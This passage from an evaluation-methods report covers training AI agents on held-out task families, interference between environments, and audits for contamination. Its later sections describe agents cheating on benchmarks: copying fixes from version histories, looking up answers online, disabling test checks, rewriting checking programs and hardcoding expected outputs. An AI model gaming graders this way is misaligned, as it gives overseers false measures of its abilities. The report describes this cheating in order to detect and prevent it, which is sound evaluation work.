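Most of the available training tasks are short. *Tev* points out that these collections increase the number of tasks, but each task is still the size of one code change or working session. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) generates tasks and their environments from scratch, and filters out any task an agent could not finish in about an hour on one machine without a GPU. That rules out most machine-learning research and anything like METR's 32-hour payment-records task. An evaluator who needs long training tasks will probably have to write some.

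The quality of generated tasks is also uneven. According to *CLI-Universe* (2026), another terminal-task generator, the usual methods produce more tasks but give limited guarantees that each task's checks are sound. A faulty grader does more damage in reinforcement learning, where the model learns to produce whatever the grader accepts. Difficulty matters too, because a model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails. To address this, *SETA* (2026) makes each generated task harder, easier or different in setting, depending on how the model is doing.

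A generator can also produce training tasks that are too similar to the test. *Meta-Task* (2026) has an agent write new tasks in the format of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work, inside a container that includes example tasks. This is a sensible way to build a better terminal agent, but if the evaluator also used Terminal-Bench as the final test, the training tasks would share its layout and grading style, and perhaps some of its solution methods. Evaluators should never give a generator a held-out task as an example.

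In *Socratic Skill Learning*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that evaluators could adapt for writing new tasks. They built 35 task families with 408 cases, some by grouping existing tasks and others by expanding a single task. To expand a task, the writers state what must stay the same and what may vary, then write more cases within those limits. Programs check that every container builds and that a reference solution passes, and an expert who did not write the case reviews it. Fifteen variants of one seed task are still one family, so an evaluator who needs variety has to start from more seed tasks.

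### Earlier work with held-out groups

Researchers were holding out whole groups of tasks before language-model agents were common. In 2021, researchers on Google's FLAN project fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, using 62 language datasets sorted into 12 clusters such as translation and sentiment analysis. To test a cluster, they trained a model without it. They also left out paraphrase detection when testing whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another, and vice versa, because the two skills are so close. Evaluators take the same precaution when they keep borderline families on the same side of the split.

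The fine-tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets without worked examples in either model's prompt. Scores on held-out clusters generally rose as the researchers added clusters to the training. But the training lowered held-out scores for versions with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

AgentTuning, a 2023 project at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, applied the idea to agents by fine-tuning Llama 2 models on 1,866 example solutions from six agent tasks and testing them on six others. The largest model did about as well as GPT-3.5 on the held-out tasks. Training on agent solutions alone gave good scores on the training tasks but transferred poorly, so the researchers mixed in ordinary conversations. The training and test tasks were not entirely distinct, since one training task involved household chores in a text game and one test task was a similar game set in a laboratory.

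The models in both projects had little or no earlier training of the kind the projects added, unlike today's models. These results are therefore better evidence for the method of holding out groups than for the size of gain an evaluator should expect now.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between agent environments more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models in one of five text environments at a time. They then tested each trained model in all five, with eight attempts at every test task.

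The held-in gain averaged 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one, while the held-out gains averaged 3.3 and 3.4 points. Gains varied widely between environments. The table gives the larger model's results, with averages and ranges calculated from the published scores.

| Test environment | What the agent does | Gain after training here | Average gain after training elsewhere | Range |
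|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Finds and buys a product in a simulated shop | +57.9 | +3.9 | −18.3 to +18.5 |
| SearchQA | Answers questions with a search engine | +14.9 | −0.1 | −1.8 to +2.1 |
| TextCraft | Makes items in a text version of Minecraft | +47.3 | +4.2 | +1.6 to +7.1 |
| ALFWorld | Does household chores in a text simulation | +65.4 | −1.4 | −9.8 to +4.9 |
| BabyAI | Moves around a grid and handles objects | +21.8 | +10.6 | +5.9 to +13.3 |

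Training in any other environment improved the BabyAI score, while SearchQA and ALFWorld scores did not improve on average. Xi and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to unhelpful feedback and strict rules about valid commands. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid command. If two of four held-out families improve as little as ALFWorld did, a real improvement in the other two may barely show in the overall average.

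The largest positive transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, plausibly because SearchQA gave the model practice with a search engine. The original model tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search box. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the important details and picked them out of the results.

Training on BabyAI had the opposite effect on WebShop, where the larger model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 percent. BabyAI supplies a list of valid actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to rely on this list. That reliance can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 percent. A training environment that helps one model can harm another from the same series, so a trial on a small model is a poor way to choose the training mix for a large one.

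Transfer between difficulty levels within one environment was much stronger. When the larger model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its success rate on the harder ones rose from 17 to 78 percent. This gives some support to training on cheap, short tasks. But Xi and colleagues sorted the tasks by how often the untrained model succeeded, and even the hard ones take at most a few dozen steps. The result is therefore only weak evidence on whether practice on half-hour tasks helps with week-long tasks.

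Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in two environments one after the other, covering all 20 ordered pairs. They report that the model kept what it had learned and gained from the sequence. The published scores support the first claim, since the score in the earlier environment fell by only 2.0 points on average while the model trained in the later one. They give less support to the second. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the final score in the later environment was lower than after training there alone, and the average difference was −2.3 points.

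Training in two environments raised scores in the three left out by an average of 3.8 points, hardly more than the 3.4 after training in one environment. The effect varied far more between particular pairs. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the other three scores by 15 points on average, while ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered them by 5.

The order sometimes made a large difference too. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 16 points higher than the reverse order, which Xi and colleagues attribute to starting with the easier environment. But the reverse order gave a WebShop score 11 points higher, so their explanation is incomplete at best. When they trained on all five environments, a random mixture did about as well as a sequence, so an evaluator might as well use a mixture and avoid choosing an order.

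### When training lowers scores elsewhere

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training environments, uses "interference" for cases where learning one task worsens performance on another. Interference, also called negative transfer, can happen because the tasks have competing objectives or pull the weights in different directions.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found it to be the usual outcome. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning in one environment, tested it in others, and ran each experiment three times. They used WebShop and ALFWorld again, along with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle on a grid, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. Because the original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, they prepared two starting versions. They gave one brief reinforcement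 learning in WebShop and the other a supervised warm-up on attempts from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld.

For the warmed-up version, further training raised the score in the training environment by 36 points on average. It lowered the scores in the other environments in all 12 combinations, by an average of 4.4 points. The version without the warm-up lost more on WebShop, where its score fell from 34 to about 15 percent after training in either ALFWorld or Sokoban.

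The two studies disagree even where they used the same pair of environments. After training in ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues' larger model gained 6 points in WebShop, while Liu and colleagues' versions lost 8 and 19. The studies used different models and settings, but what the models had already learned probably matters most. Liu and colleagues had just taught their models some of the skills they went on to test, so the models had recent learning to lose. A current frontier model has had extensive agent training, which makes it closer to Liu and colleagues' models. Careless fine-tuning could therefore make it score lower than it would have without fine-tuning.

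Liu and colleagues settled on two properties of a training environment that predict how much harm it does elsewhere. They measured information richness as the average number of characters the environment shows the agent at each step. They measured planning complexity as the average length of an attempt, counting every failure as the maximum of 50 steps. The table uses the warmed-up version, and the last column is calculated from their scores.

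| Training environment | Characters per step | Steps per attempt | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Training on the environments with a lot to read and long plans did the least harm. Realism did not predict harm, since an abstract box puzzle did less than ALFWorld, a simulated household. But there were only four environments, and the planning measure partly reflects how often the agent failed. ALFWorld is also barely below the top two on that measure.

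Another explanation is that the more the model learns in the training environment, the more it loses elsewhere. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained on Sokoban for twice as long, until the Sokoban gain reached 68 points. The average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, still less than after training on ALFWorld. They call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive, which seems right.

They also tested three ways of limiting the losses:

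- **Irrelevant detail.** In half of the training attempts, they added text that had no bearing on the task, such as the colour of a wall. This raised scores in unseen environments by 2.8 points on average. In 14 of 15 combinations, though, the score stayed below where it had been before reinforcement learning, so the added text reduced the harm and rarely produced positive transfer.
- **Written reasoning.** After ALFWorld training, the warmed-up model scored 30.5 percent in WebShop if it reasoned step by step, and 1.0 percent if it trained and acted without reasoning. There were exceptions, including a WebShop-trained model that did better at Sokoban without reasoning.
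- **The warm-up.** After Sokoban training, the warmed-up version's WebShop score fell from 38.3 to only 34.0. But the warm-up left out Sokoban, and skill there became more fragile. After WebShop training, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1 to 9.0, while without the warm-up it had stayed level.

Evaluators can use the irrelevant detail and the reasoning, but the warm-up can't protect the held-out families. It protects only the environments it includes, and including a held-out family would mean training on the test tasks.

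Interference also occurs in social tasks. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes training a small model in each of six environments, most of them involving negotiation. Training on job offer negotiation improved performance in most of the other environments, while training on meeting scheduling caused large drops in some. Transfer was often much stronger in one direction than the other, so an evaluator can't assume that if training on family A helps with family B, training on B will help with A.

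### Task types inside one simulated house

*ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that at first looks much more encouraging. Its system improves an agent by rewriting the agent's scaffold, without changing the model's weights. In each of ten rounds, one component diagnoses the agent's failures, another keeps a list of unresolved problems, and a third edits the scaffold to fix a few of them.

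For ALFWorld, they tuned the program on one type of chore, finding an object, cleaning it and putting it somewhere, with 153 training tasks and 15 validation tasks. The tuned agent succeeded on 94.0 percent of the 134 official test tasks, which cover every type of chore, and on 86.7 percent of 30 new cleaning tasks. A hand-written agent scored 70.9 and 76.7 percent on the same two sets. Three complete repetitions of the tuning averaged 93.3 percent on the official set, so the result was not due to one lucky run.

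This is still weak evidence of transfer between families. All the chores take place in the same kind of simulated house, with the same commands and the same test of success. Most of the other chores also involve finding an object, carrying it and putting it down. The chores count as one family under the rule from the previous section because they share an unusual environment and a grader. The official set also includes cleaning tasks, so it doesn't test only new types.

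The system also had help from outside the cleaning tasks, because before tuning it searched the web for public information about the benchmark, including common failures and useful strategies. Without that search, it scored 82.8 percent on the official set. Jiang and colleagues excluded solutions to particular tasks, but general advice about ALFWorld could easily have covered chores other than cleaning.

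Specialisation can occur even inside one house. Two rival methods beat the hand-written agent on new cleaning tasks, both scoring 83.3 percent, but did worse than it on the wider set, scoring 59.7 and 69.4 percent. An evaluator who tested only on cleaning tasks would have called all three methods improvements.

### Security challenges and terminal tasks

Work on security agents is closer to what autonomy evaluators need. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 9,464 simulated transcripts based on published solutions from participants in 543 hacking competitions. In each transcript, one language model played the contestant and another imitated the computer. The researchers excluded all competitions that supplied tasks for their three test benchmarks.

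| Test benchmark | Level | Challenges | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | High school | 91 | 65.9% | 82.4% |
| NYU CTF Bench | University | 192 | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |

After training, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters solved 108 of 323 challenges, up from 71. If each competition counts as a family, this is transfer to new families in a known domain. But the training transcripts imitated the scaffold used in the test, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the scaffold.

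Results from other models in the study suggest that the interface matters a good deal. A 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned for software repair solved none of the 323 challenges before the security training. Afterward it solved 16.7 percent, almost the same as a general-purpose model of that size with the same training. Plausibly, the repair model could not work with the unfamiliar scaffold at first, and much of its gain came from learning the basics of using it.

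Fewer training examples may be enough. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports gains of up to 9.9 points on the same three benchmarks from only 486 solutions, which the researchers had checked by running them. The best model reached 31.9 percent, compared with 33.4 percent for Zhuo and colleagues' best, which used almost twenty times as many transcripts. An evaluator could feasibly collect a few hundred solutions. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on security challenges and tested it in the same domain.

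*LiteCoder-Terminal* tests transfer to tasks slightly further from the training tasks. It reports training models on about 11,200 solutions to machine-generated terminal tasks, then testing them on three versions of Terminal-Bench and on SWE-bench, which consists of real software repairs. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the average Terminal-Bench score rose from 3.6 to 13.7 percent, and the SWE-bench score rose from 1.2 to 5.2 percent. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the Terminal-Bench average rose from 14.1 to 22.8 percent, and the SWE-bench score rose from 5.8 to 13.0 percent.

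The SWE-bench gains are 40 to 80 percent as large as the Terminal-Bench gains, whereas in Xi and colleagues' games the held-out gain was less than a tenth of the held-in gain. The comparison is rough, because Terminal-Bench was itself new to the model and the training methods differ. Much of the contrast is probably due to the terminal agent using the same scaffold throughout, while each game had its own commands. This suggests that an autonomy suite built around one command line will show more transfer than a collection of games.

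*LiteCoder-Terminal* also reports an experiment that removed one of ten subject areas from the training at a time. With everything included, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score was 13.7 percent. Removing games lowered it by 2.5 points, removing security by 2.2, and removing scientific computing by only 0.3. No single subject accounts for more than a quarter of the total gain. The scores cover the entire benchmark, not the missing subject alone, so an evaluator can't use them to tell how the model did on a held-out family, such as security tasks after training without any.

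*Terminal-World* (2026) reports that a model trained on 5,700 terminal solutions matched or beat a rival model on five benchmarks outside the terminal, including mathematics and database queries. The rival had trained on about 490,000 examples, nearly half of them in mathematics, coding and software repair, but the extra data gave it no advantage on these benchmarks. Determining whether terminal training improved the first model's mathematics would require a comparison with the same model before training.

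All these gains are hard to project onto a frontier model because the small models usually learned from a stronger model's solutions. Zhuo and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to generate their transcripts, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes a similar arrangement. An evaluator testing the strongest model available has no stronger model to supply solutions, so they must come from humans or the model's own attempts.

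In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, the 4-billion-parameter model had a further round of training on the better of its own two attempts at each task. This added 0.8 points, compared with 10 from training on the supplied solutions. The experiment was small, with 602 tasks, and Xi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can add far more inside a training environment. Still, an evaluator shouldn't expect a frontier model to gain as much on new families as a small model gains from a good teacher.

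### What carries over

The studies support parts of METR's expectation that fixes to simple bad habits will carry over widely, and leave other parts open.

| What the model might learn | Evidence across tasks | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and a command line | Terminal practice improved software repair in the same scaffold | Good support when the interface stays the same |
| Searching and reading results | Transferred from SearchQA to WebShop | Support between tasks that both involve searching |
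| Persistence after a failure | An ALFWorld-trained agent kept repeating nearly identical searches in SearchQA | No clear support |
| Time management | Agents took fewer steps in their training environment | Not tested on new families |
| Checking work | Overconfidence caused over a tenth of failures in every setting | Training on success alone seems insufficient |
| Domain method | Security practice helped with challenges from other competitions | Supported within a domain |
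| Environment quirks | Reliance on BabyAI's action lists probably hurt in WebShop | Can do harm |

Evidence is missing on the habits that matter most for long autonomous work. An agent that takes fewer steps may have learned to plan its time, or it may only have learned where things are in a familiar environment. Xi and colleagues found that even after training, agents often became confident too early and stopped checking their work. They used a language model to sort the failures, so the exact share of each failure type is uncertain. If the grader rewards only the final answer, a model can earn full marks without checking its work, so training does little to encourage checking.

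An evaluator can measure these habits on the development families by counting how often the agent submits with most of its budget left, repeats a failed command or skips an available test. If those counts fall and the score rises, the evaluator has a better idea of what the training changed. If the score rises but the counts stay the same, the model has probably learned something narrower.

### A training mix for twelve families

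In the earlier example of 36 tasks in 12 families of three, six families are used for training, two for development and four for the final test. The training families supply only 18 tasks, so the evaluator needs material from outside the suite. The numbers in these rules are judgements, because no study has tested which mix works best for a suite of this kind.

1. **Fix the held-out families before looking for outside tasks.** Apply the same family rule to every candidate, and discard any that would belong to a held-out family. Whoever writes new tasks should not see the held-out ones.
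2. **Add families before adding variants.** Ten outside families with ten tasks each are a better start than one generator's thousand versions of the same job. Give each family a similar share of the training attempts, so that a large benchmark doesn't dominate.
3. **Match the working conditions more closely than the subject.** Use the scaffold that the test will use, and include long outputs, many steps and a real budget. Leave out the held-out families' subjects if the aim is to find ability the model already had, and include them if the aim is to bound an attacker.
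4. **Vary the feedback.** Some tasks should give helpful error messages and others very little. Keep environments that list the valid actions to a small share, perhaps a tenth, and add some irrelevant detail to the rest.
5. **Build the desired habits into the tasks.** Include problems where the obvious approach fails, where a quick check exposes a mistake and where poor use of time costs marks. Good final answers alone may not teach any of this.
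6. **Choose tasks that the model sometimes solves.** Start with easier ones if it rarely succeeds, mix the families in a single run, and let the model reason in writing during both training and testing.
7. **Try the mix on the model under test.** Compare its development scores before and after, and replace sources that seem to cause a drop. With two development families, only a large drop is a reliable warning.
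8. **Keep the original model's score.** If fine-tuning lowers performance on the held-out families, the lower score is not evidence that the model is less capable. An evaluator who needs an upper bound should use the higher of the two.

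## How held-out tasks leak into training, and how to check

A family split keeps known relatives of the test tasks out of the training set, but information about a held-out task can still reach the model or the people tuning it. It can come through the text of other tasks, files on the training machines, the web, the model's earlier training, the task writers, repeated use of held-out scores, and tricks that exploit the graders. Each route needs its own check, and most of these take little effort.

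### Copied and paraphrased tasks

Suppose a web server in one held-out server-repair task won't start because old logs have filled the disk. A public training collection may contain the same fault with a different company name and different wording. The usual check searches the training data for text that also appears in the test, but this catches few paraphrases.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how few reworded duplicates of test problems filters remove from training data. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data, for duplicates, meaning items that would teach the solution to a test problem in different words. They found at least one duplicate for 76 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark of competition programming, and for every problem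 in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They then tried the filters that AI developers describe in their reports, along with some standard ones. No single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the confirmed duplicates. All the filters together removed 11 percent for CodeForces and 0.6 percent for MBPP.

Training on duplicates of some tasks can also raise scores on tasks that were not duplicated. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Scores on a related benchmark did not improve, but it was a weak control because the model scored close to chance on it. With a more realistic mix of 500 reworked problems among 10,000 training examples, the model scored 10 to 11 points higher on the untouched half than a model trained on clean data. Results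 differed for other tasks. Reworked logic puzzles hardly helped, and reworked MBPP problems also improved scores on a related benchmark.

An evaluator who finds a copy of a held-out task in the training data should therefore remove the copy and retrain, or stop counting the whole family as held out. Either is safer than only deleting that task from the final test. These experiments copied half a benchmark, so one copied task among hundreds would probably have much less effect, but in a family of three it would be a third of the family.

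### An overlap audit, step by step

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a good example of a text audit in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*. They generated 1,535 terminal tasks, fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions to them, and reported higher scores on all 12 test benchmarks, including a 14-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Copied tasks could have explained these gains, so they compared the training tasks with all 3,251 test items.

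1. **Collect the text.** They took the full instructions of each training task and the problem statement or user request of each test item. They left out reference answers and grading criteria.
2. **Normalise it.** They put everything in lower case and split it into words and numbers, so that differences in formatting could not hide a match.
3. **Search for exact spans.** They looked for any run of 13 or 14 consecutive words that appeared in both a training task and a test item, and found none.
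4. **Search for near-duplicates.** One score counts the distinct five-word runs that two texts share and divides by the number that appear in either. Two 204-word descriptions have 200 such runs each, so if they share 20, the score is 20/380, or 0.05. The highest score in the audit was 0.006. A second score compares single words and word pairs, with more weight on rare ones. It can reach 1, and the highest value was 0.08. A third search, adapted to formulas and symbols, found 405 pairs with a short run in common.
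5. **Choose pairs to read.** For each benchmark they took the ten closest pairs on the weighted-word score and the five closest on each of the other two measures. After removing repeats, they had 190.
6. **Judge the meaning.** A language model read both descriptions in full and compared their goals, starting conditions, data, constraints and criteria for completion. It could label a pair clean, contaminated or uncertain, and it labelled all 190 clean.

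The 405 short matches show why the last step is necessary. More than half came from a set of cipher puzzles, and the ones the judge read were unrelated tasks.

### What an overlap audit misses

The formulas covered about five million pairs, but the judge checked at most 20 for each benchmark. Checking so few pairs can miss many duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for 28 percent of CodeForces problems when they looked only at the closest match to each, and for 76 percent when they looked at the closest hundred in each dataset. A collection of 1,535 tasks can contain far fewer duplicates than the 260 gigabytes of text they searched, so the clean result from Zou and colleagues is still plausible. With a small suite, a judge model can check every pair. For example, 12 held-out tasks and 300 training tasks make only 3,600 pairs. A person should check some of the verdicts, because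 the judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used missed 30 percent of one kind of partial duplicate.

The audit's most serious gap is that it didn't compare solutions. Much of the same matching code would solve both METR's fuzzy-matching and payment-records tasks, even if their descriptions were entirely different. The judge was also instructed to treat shared tools, subject knowledge and common work patterns as clean. That is reasonable for detecting copied tasks, but it means two tasks from the same family could easily pass, so a clean audit doesn't show that a held-out family is new.

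The easiest remedy is to add a sentence or two on the main steps of each reference solution and have the judge compare those as well. This applies the comparison of methods used in the original sorting to training tasks from outside the suite.

Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* that semantic similarity ignores how a model behaves after training. They used a more direct measure, fine-tuning a separate copy of a model on each of 309 tasks. For each pair of tasks, they compared how much probability the two copies gave to the correct answers for one of the tasks. If the two copies do about equally well, the tasks are close, however different their wording. For long agent tasks, this method requires a set of solutions and a training run for each task, so a small team might reserve it for a few doubtful pairs. The team must also discard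 every copy trained on a held-out task.

### Shared files, templates and graders

Authors often build all of a suite's containers from one template. If the template includes a folder with the graders for every task, an agent training on data-cleaning tasks can read the grader for a held-out server-repair task. An audit that compares task descriptions would miss this leak if the descriptions have nothing in common.

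*Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents with a mixture of tasks, reports that models found reference solutions in both training and test environments. Some recovered a fix from the project's version history, and others copied finished code from a leftover build folder or a parallel source directory. The researchers removed these files along with installed copies of the target projects. They also isolated and restored the test files so that agents could not change their scores by editing them.

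An evaluator can check for this route by listing the files in every container, ignoring the operating system and standard packages, and looking for identical files on both sides of the split. Reading the template once will catch most of the rest. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning for a large model, describes a more thorough check. A dedicated agent tried to exploit each training environment, the researchers fixed what it found, and they repeated this until it found nothing more. Passing this check shows only that the environments resist that agent, so it is best to use one at least as capable as the model under test.

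### Solutions on the web

An agent that searches for an error message during training may land on a page of walkthroughs that also covers a held-out security challenge. It may also look up the answer during the final test. The evaluator has to read training transcripts to catch the first kind of leak and test transcripts to catch the second.

The best public evidence comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. CAISI built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. The tool gives several language models each transcript and the intended solution, and they rate their confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10. For its reported results, CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) gives the share of transcripts in which an agent succeeded by cheating.

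| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of transcripts, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server instead of using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Hamin and Edelman call the first two rows solution contamination and the last two grader gaming. CAISI found few online lookups on Cybench's 40 challenges, with three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for the earlier o3 and none for any other model.

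These rates may understate the problem for an evaluator who fine-tunes. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST, cites research in which more capable models generally cheated more. NIST also cites an experiment in which blocking a site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered performance by about 15 percent. In a final test of 12 tasks, one answer found online raises the score by about 8 percentage points. During reinforcement learning, a successful lookup earns a reward, so training can make rare lookups common.

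According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre now runs its coding tests fully offline but allows package installation and a list of approved sites in its cybersecurity tests. Installing software was the most common use of the internet in its transcripts, so a complete block would have made some tasks unrealistically hard. OpenAI similarly blocked websites in its gpt-oss experiment. An autonomy evaluator should apply these restrictions during training as well as testing.

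The centre had also not told agents that they weren't allowed to look up Cybench answers. It now puts such rules in the instructions and recommends enforcing them by discarding attempts that break them or scoring those attempts as failures.

For held-out sets, CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. If the split is by task family, the published transcripts should come from the training and development families, since a transcript from a held-out family could contain the solution method for every task in that family. CAISI also suggests releasing written solutions only on request. Its reviewer models needed the solutions, but later models might be trained on them.

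### Solutions the model already knew

A model may have learned the solution to a held-out task before the evaluator received the model. For example, it might type the exact command that repairs a server before reading any logs. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to solve it, because some tests required information missing from the task description.

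An evaluator can run a similar check by giving the original model the opening of a held-out task and asking it to continue. Prior knowledge raises the score both before and after fine-tuning, but its effect may not cancel completely when the gain is calculated, because training can also make the model more likely to use a solution it remembers.

METR recommends collecting specific evidence before excluding a task as memorised:

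- The agent quotes an existing solution at length.
- The solution appears many times in the model's original training data, or a developer is known to have fine-tuned the model on it.
- The agent scores highly despite poor reasoning or strategy.
- The agent writes a working solution straight out on a task that normally takes repeated testing and debugging.

METR warns that a high score compared with other tasks is not sufficient evidence of memorisation. This warning matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because an evaluator who discards every surprising success will make a capable model look safe. If the evidence suggests that memorisation raised the score significantly, METR advises excluding the task and recalculating the weights of the others. In a small suite with several memorised tasks, the evaluator may have to write replacements.

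Release dates are a useful but imperfect check for leaks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training a coding model on 1,700 tasks and testing it on six outside benchmarks. Four of the six came out after the researchers had collected the training tasks, so nobody could have copied the training tasks from them. But one of the six, Terminal-Bench 4, is a revised benchmark, which can include tasks from earlier versions. Dates also don't rule out leaks through older public material that a new benchmark's authors used as a basis for their tasks.

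### Task writers and repeated testing

Held-out tasks can leak through the people who write the training tasks. An engineer who has spent a week debugging the held-out server repairs may then, without meaning to, write training tasks that repeat the same faults, such as full disks and wrong file permissions. A text search would not find this kind of leak. People who write training tasks should therefore not see the held-out ones, and a record of who has opened which files shows whether they have.

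A small team may not have enough people to separate the two roles. It can instead mix its own training tasks with tasks by outside writers, remove the writers' names, and ask someone who knows the held-out tasks to pick the most similar task in the mix for each one. If the team's own tasks are picked much more often than their share of the mix would predict, the team's writers were probably drawing on what they knew about the held-out tasks. With only a few dozen tasks, this check will detect only strong imitation.

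Held-out scores can also influence the tuning, as they did when Tu and Tu used them to choose among three trained copies. Reporting the best held-out score from several learning rates, or from several saved versions of one training run, raises the reported score in the same way.

To keep held-out scores from influencing the choice of settings, the evaluator fixes every setting in writing before the first held-out run and then records every run, including failed ones. It helps if someone outside the tuning team keeps the held-out tasks and runs the test. If the log lists nine runs but the report gives only one score, readers can ask how that score was chosen.

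Comparing scores on the development and test families gives a rough check on both problems. METR treats a development score well above the test score as a sign that the evaluator has fitted the agent too closely to the development tasks. If the test score is much higher and the two sets are about equally difficult, leakage is one possible reason, though with so few families chance is often another.

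### Tricks that fool graders

Suppose a grader in a training family checks only that an output file exists. The agent learns to write an empty file, and the trick also works in a held-out family by the same author. The held-out score then rises even though the agent has not become better at the tasks.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how such habits start and spread. They gave small models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle or edit either file so that a wrong answer passed. A second, hidden check recorded whether it had actually solved the puzzle.

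The researchers first fine-tuned the models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the visible check, including the about 1.2 percent that passed by cheating. Only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning. Several of the others also learned to cheat when they were fine-tuned first, and one cheated on 96 percent of puzzles by the end. Another, Llama 3.1 8B, almost never cheated.

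The cheating then spread to different tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, one model's rate of cheating rose from 4 to 41 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests. The models that learned from the o4-mini solutions had mostly rewritten the checking program on the puzzles, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected test answers into their code. Separate graders for each family are therefore only partial protection. A search for the original trick would have missed the new one, which is a good reason to look for cheating in general. These were small models on short tasks, so the rates may not apply to a frontier agent.

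When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions from one model's fine-tuning data, its cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and it solved more puzzles honestly than under any other remedy they tried. Zou and colleagues took a similar precaution with their terminal tasks. They used a language model to screen each complete solution, without giving the model the outcome, and removed any that relied on leaked answers, broke the task's rules, or were incoherent or unproductive. In total, they removed 218 of 3,070 solutions.

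Three checks can detect a habit of cheating in the trained model. The evaluator can score the held-out attempts with a second grader that uses different test values, and can compare protected files before and after each attempt. The third check uses tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of rewarding bad behaviour in training, measures cheating with copies of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. An evaluator can run a few dozen such tasks before and after fine-tuning. If the pass rate rises, the training has taught the model to cheat, and some of the held-out gain may come from cheating.

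### Checks in order of cost

A team of two or three people can do most of the checks below in a week or two. Their order is a judgement based on typical effort, and each check is worth doing before starting the next.

1. **Keep records.** List who has seen the held-out tasks, fix the settings in writing and start a log of held-out runs. This takes an hour.
2. **Search the text.** Run the exact-span and near-duplicate searches on every training and held-out task. An ordinary laptop is enough.
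3. **Clean the containers.** Compare files across the split, then remove version histories, old builds, solutions and graders that the agent doesn't need.
4. **Restrict the web.** Work offline where possible and otherwise use a list of approved sites, in training as well as testing.
5. **Compare meaning and method.** Have a judge model read every pair of training and held-out tasks, including a short summary of each solution. A person then reads the pairs it flags and a sample of those it clears.
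6. **Test the original model's memory.** Ask it to continue the held-out task descriptions and to state the solutions without using any tools.
7. **Read transcripts.** Filter the example solutions before training. After the test, read every held-out success, since there will be few, and let a model screen the training attempts.
8. **Measure cheating.** Run the impossible tasks before and after training, and apply the second grader to the held-out attempts.
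9. **Attack the environments.** Have a capable agent look for exploits in both the training and the held-out containers, and repeat after each fix.
10. **Commission a new family.** Ask an outside author who has seen neither side of the split to write one, and use it once. It costs the most, but none of the team's own choices could have shaped it.

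## A worked case: OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss on security challenges

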